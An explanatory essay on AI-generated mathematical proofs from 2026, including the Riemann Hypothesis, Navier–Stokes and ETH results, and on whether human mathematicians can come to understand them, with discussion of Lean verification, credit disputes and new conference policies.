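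The new 3SUM method won't save anyone much time. Ignoring constant factors, it would cut the number of steps by less than 2% for a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers before the saving reached half. Nearly all of the result's value lies in the idea, because it shows that a barrier people had believed in for decades doesn't exist. It therefore matters that two people could improve the proof, since strengthening a result, unlike merely checking it, usually takes some sense of why it works.

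The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods multiply the work by a factor smaller than two. Under the hypothesis, no method could get this factor below some fixed number above 1. The hypothesis is false, because a new algorithm eventually beats any such number, however close to 1. OpenAI released a refutation with a Lean proof, and Anthropic posted another, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in his October 2026 post *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

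Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had proved that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions until OpenAI's AI did. This was half of a Millennium Prize problem; the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. The five experts who accepted the proof also complained, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. They could hardly have made that complaint without following the argument well enough to recognise where its ideas came from.

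A similar quarrel arose over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI announced a Lean-certified proof that a fluid obeying these equations can reach infinite speed at some points. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Alpöge, which built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied it. Whoever was right, the dispute suggests that the ideas in the proof didn't look completely alien to the mathematicians involved, since people don't argue over credit for ideas that do.

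### The Riemann proof after two weeks

The best precedent for understanding the Riemann proof came from Claude's earlier work on the same problem. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude wrote a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the paper, worked out how it related to earlier research and wrote a concise note for experts.

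The full proof arrived in November without any such note. Alpöge's announcement was four pages long. Landymore reports that his original figure of more than 250,000 pages for the written version was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000. For comparison, the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs people have produced, takes up well over 10,000 journal pages.

One independent checking program accepted the full Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in under 28 minutes, according to results that Sutherland (2026) logged on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said there was "much work to be done to understand the mathematical details" (quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026). In *After the heroes*,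 McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who has done much to popularise Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

People do understand the outline. The atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians already understood well. The familiar steps are roughly as follows. The number of primes up to x is close to what a simple formula predicts, and each zero of the zeta function makes the error swing back and forth. A zero on Riemann's line contributes swings of about x<sup>0.5</sup>, and a zero to the right of the line contributes larger ones. When x is 10<sup>20</sup>, a zero at 0.6 would produce swings of about 10<sup>12</sup> instead of 10<sup>10</sup>. So if a suitable sum over primes never rises much above x<sup>0.5</sup> throughout long enough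 stretches of numbers, there are no zeros to the right of the line. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

The hard part is showing that the sum stays small. For this the proof uses theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested chaining about √x of them, which would be ten billion when x is 10<sup>20</sup>. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the announcement, in which Alpöge predicts that this suggestion alone will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He had guided Claude to the right setting, but he writes that it "far outpaced" him near the end. Even Alpöge, the person closest to the proof, had not turned it into an explanation, and he later said he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway.

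Other people's accounts stop at about the same place. Rubinstein's draft leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved, and he needs them for the main inequality. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on Rubinstein's account and Sernau's rewritten proof, but she didn't derive the crucial arithmetic bound. After two weeks, mathematicians could explain why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis but had made much less progress on explaining why the estimate is true.

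Mathematicians were working intensively on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of them crowding into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist there, talk about it. Sernau and his colleagues had also released a second edition of their shorter version, meant for people to read. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition, so the shortest proof isn't necessarily the easiest to understand.

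It isn't clear whether the hard part contains any new kind of idea. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Tao had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of the computer Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by searching further than a person could. He notes that he isn't a mathematician and that he produced his analysis automatically. Alpöge's account sounds different, because he describes combining two ideas, one of them "new and shocking".

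*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that commentators first took for a mistake. Go players came to understand that move and improved once programs showed more of their reasoning. If people come to understand the Riemann proof too, it will count as another success for human understanding, but it is far too early to say whether they will.

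### Papers that their authors don't understand

A person can now check a proof without understanding any of it. McBurnett, who isn't a specialist, downloaded all the Lean proofs from OpenAI's release of 372 results and confirmed that they were internally consistent, though he says he didn't understand any of them.

The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference adopted experimental rules for 2027 in response. Authors may still use AI, but each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work, nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The conference listed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as each of the previous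 two editions received.

A video is a weak test of an author's understanding, since the author could learn a script written by an AI, and a live conversation is harder to fake. Fortnow's November 2026 post *How Will We Judge?* describes a related proposal from a group of theory faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them.

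These rules address a shortage of time more than a limit on human minds. If the STOC videos last ten minutes each, one person would need about seven working weeks to watch them all and far longer to understand the papers. In his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results. He also wants each theorem to end up with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

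Mathematicians were finding short proofs to replace long ones well before they had computers. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, with a gap in it, that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it, and 25 years later Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages.

### How much the successes show

The cases that people have finished working through are what Egan and Deutsch would expect. Mathematicians had failed to find the Jacobian map for 87 years, but a day after seeing it, they could connect it with school algebra. The 3SUM and 3-SAT results overturned assumptions that a large part of computer science relied on, and people could improve or simplify the proofs. So far, there is no 2026 result that specialists have worked on for years without understanding it.

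But the models that made these discoveries had learned mathematics from human writing. A Lean proof also has to build everything from definitions in the system, and people wrote Lean's library of mathematics for their own use. A model can define a new concept, but only in terms of existing ones. So whatever these models discover reaches us in something close to our own language. Aliens who had developed mathematics separately might organise it around concepts that would take us centuries to reach. They could still write their proofs in Lean, but we might only be able to check them, not understand them.

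AlphaZero is a better test because it had no human teachers, and it still arrived at many human chess concepts. That is some evidence that different minds working on the same problem converge. However, people invented chess and chose rules they could enjoy thinking about, so the result may not extend to subjects that people didn't design, such as fluid dynamics or the prime numbers.

A more serious problem is that we hear about successes sooner than failures. Suppose machines make 100 discoveries, and people can understand 50 of them within a month but can never understand the other 50. A year later, a list of the settled cases would contain 50 successes and no failures, because nobody can declare a failure final. The other 50 would look like work in progress. The record so far would look much the same whether people could understand every machine discovery or only half of them. The results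 that are easiest to explain may also get the most attention, and a three-line map is easier to write about than a 60,000-page proof.

For the same reason, the current state of the Riemann proof is little evidence for a ceiling on human comprehension, since two weeks is a very short time to understand a proof. Grigori Perelman's papers proving the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, came to about 70 pages. Several teams of experts took until 2006 to publish complete accounts, which ran to hundreds of pages, and nobody inferred from this that Perelman's mind was beyond human comprehension.

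Understanding has stayed incomplete for longer in an older case. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand configurations and proved that four colours are enough for any map drawn on a flat surface. In 1997 four other mathematicians published a simpler proof that still needed a computer to check 633. Any mathematician can learn the strategy, which is to show that every map must contain one of the listed configurations and that none of them can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. But many have felt that the proof doesn't explain why four colours are enough. As with the chess tables, there may be little more to understand, and the case doesn't show that some other mind finds the theorem obvious.

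People also had a lot of help from machines in 2026. Rubinstein wrote his draft with three AI models, and Tao discussed the Jacobian problem with a chatbot. Their understanding still counts, just as a student's does when it comes from a teacher. But these successes came quickly partly because the models are good at explaining things to us. A superior mind that couldn't or wouldn't explain its ideas would leave us to work with its results alone, as chess players do with the tables.

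OpenAI's 372 results would allow a fairer test, because they all came out at once. Someone could choose 40 of them at random, before anyone knows which are easy to explain, and ask specialists after one year, five years and twenty years whether they can reconstruct the main idea of each proof without looking at it. If the number they could explain kept rising towards 40, that would support the view that people can understand whatever they are given. If it stopped at 25 while machines kept using the other 15 to prove new theorems, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit to human understanding than there is now.
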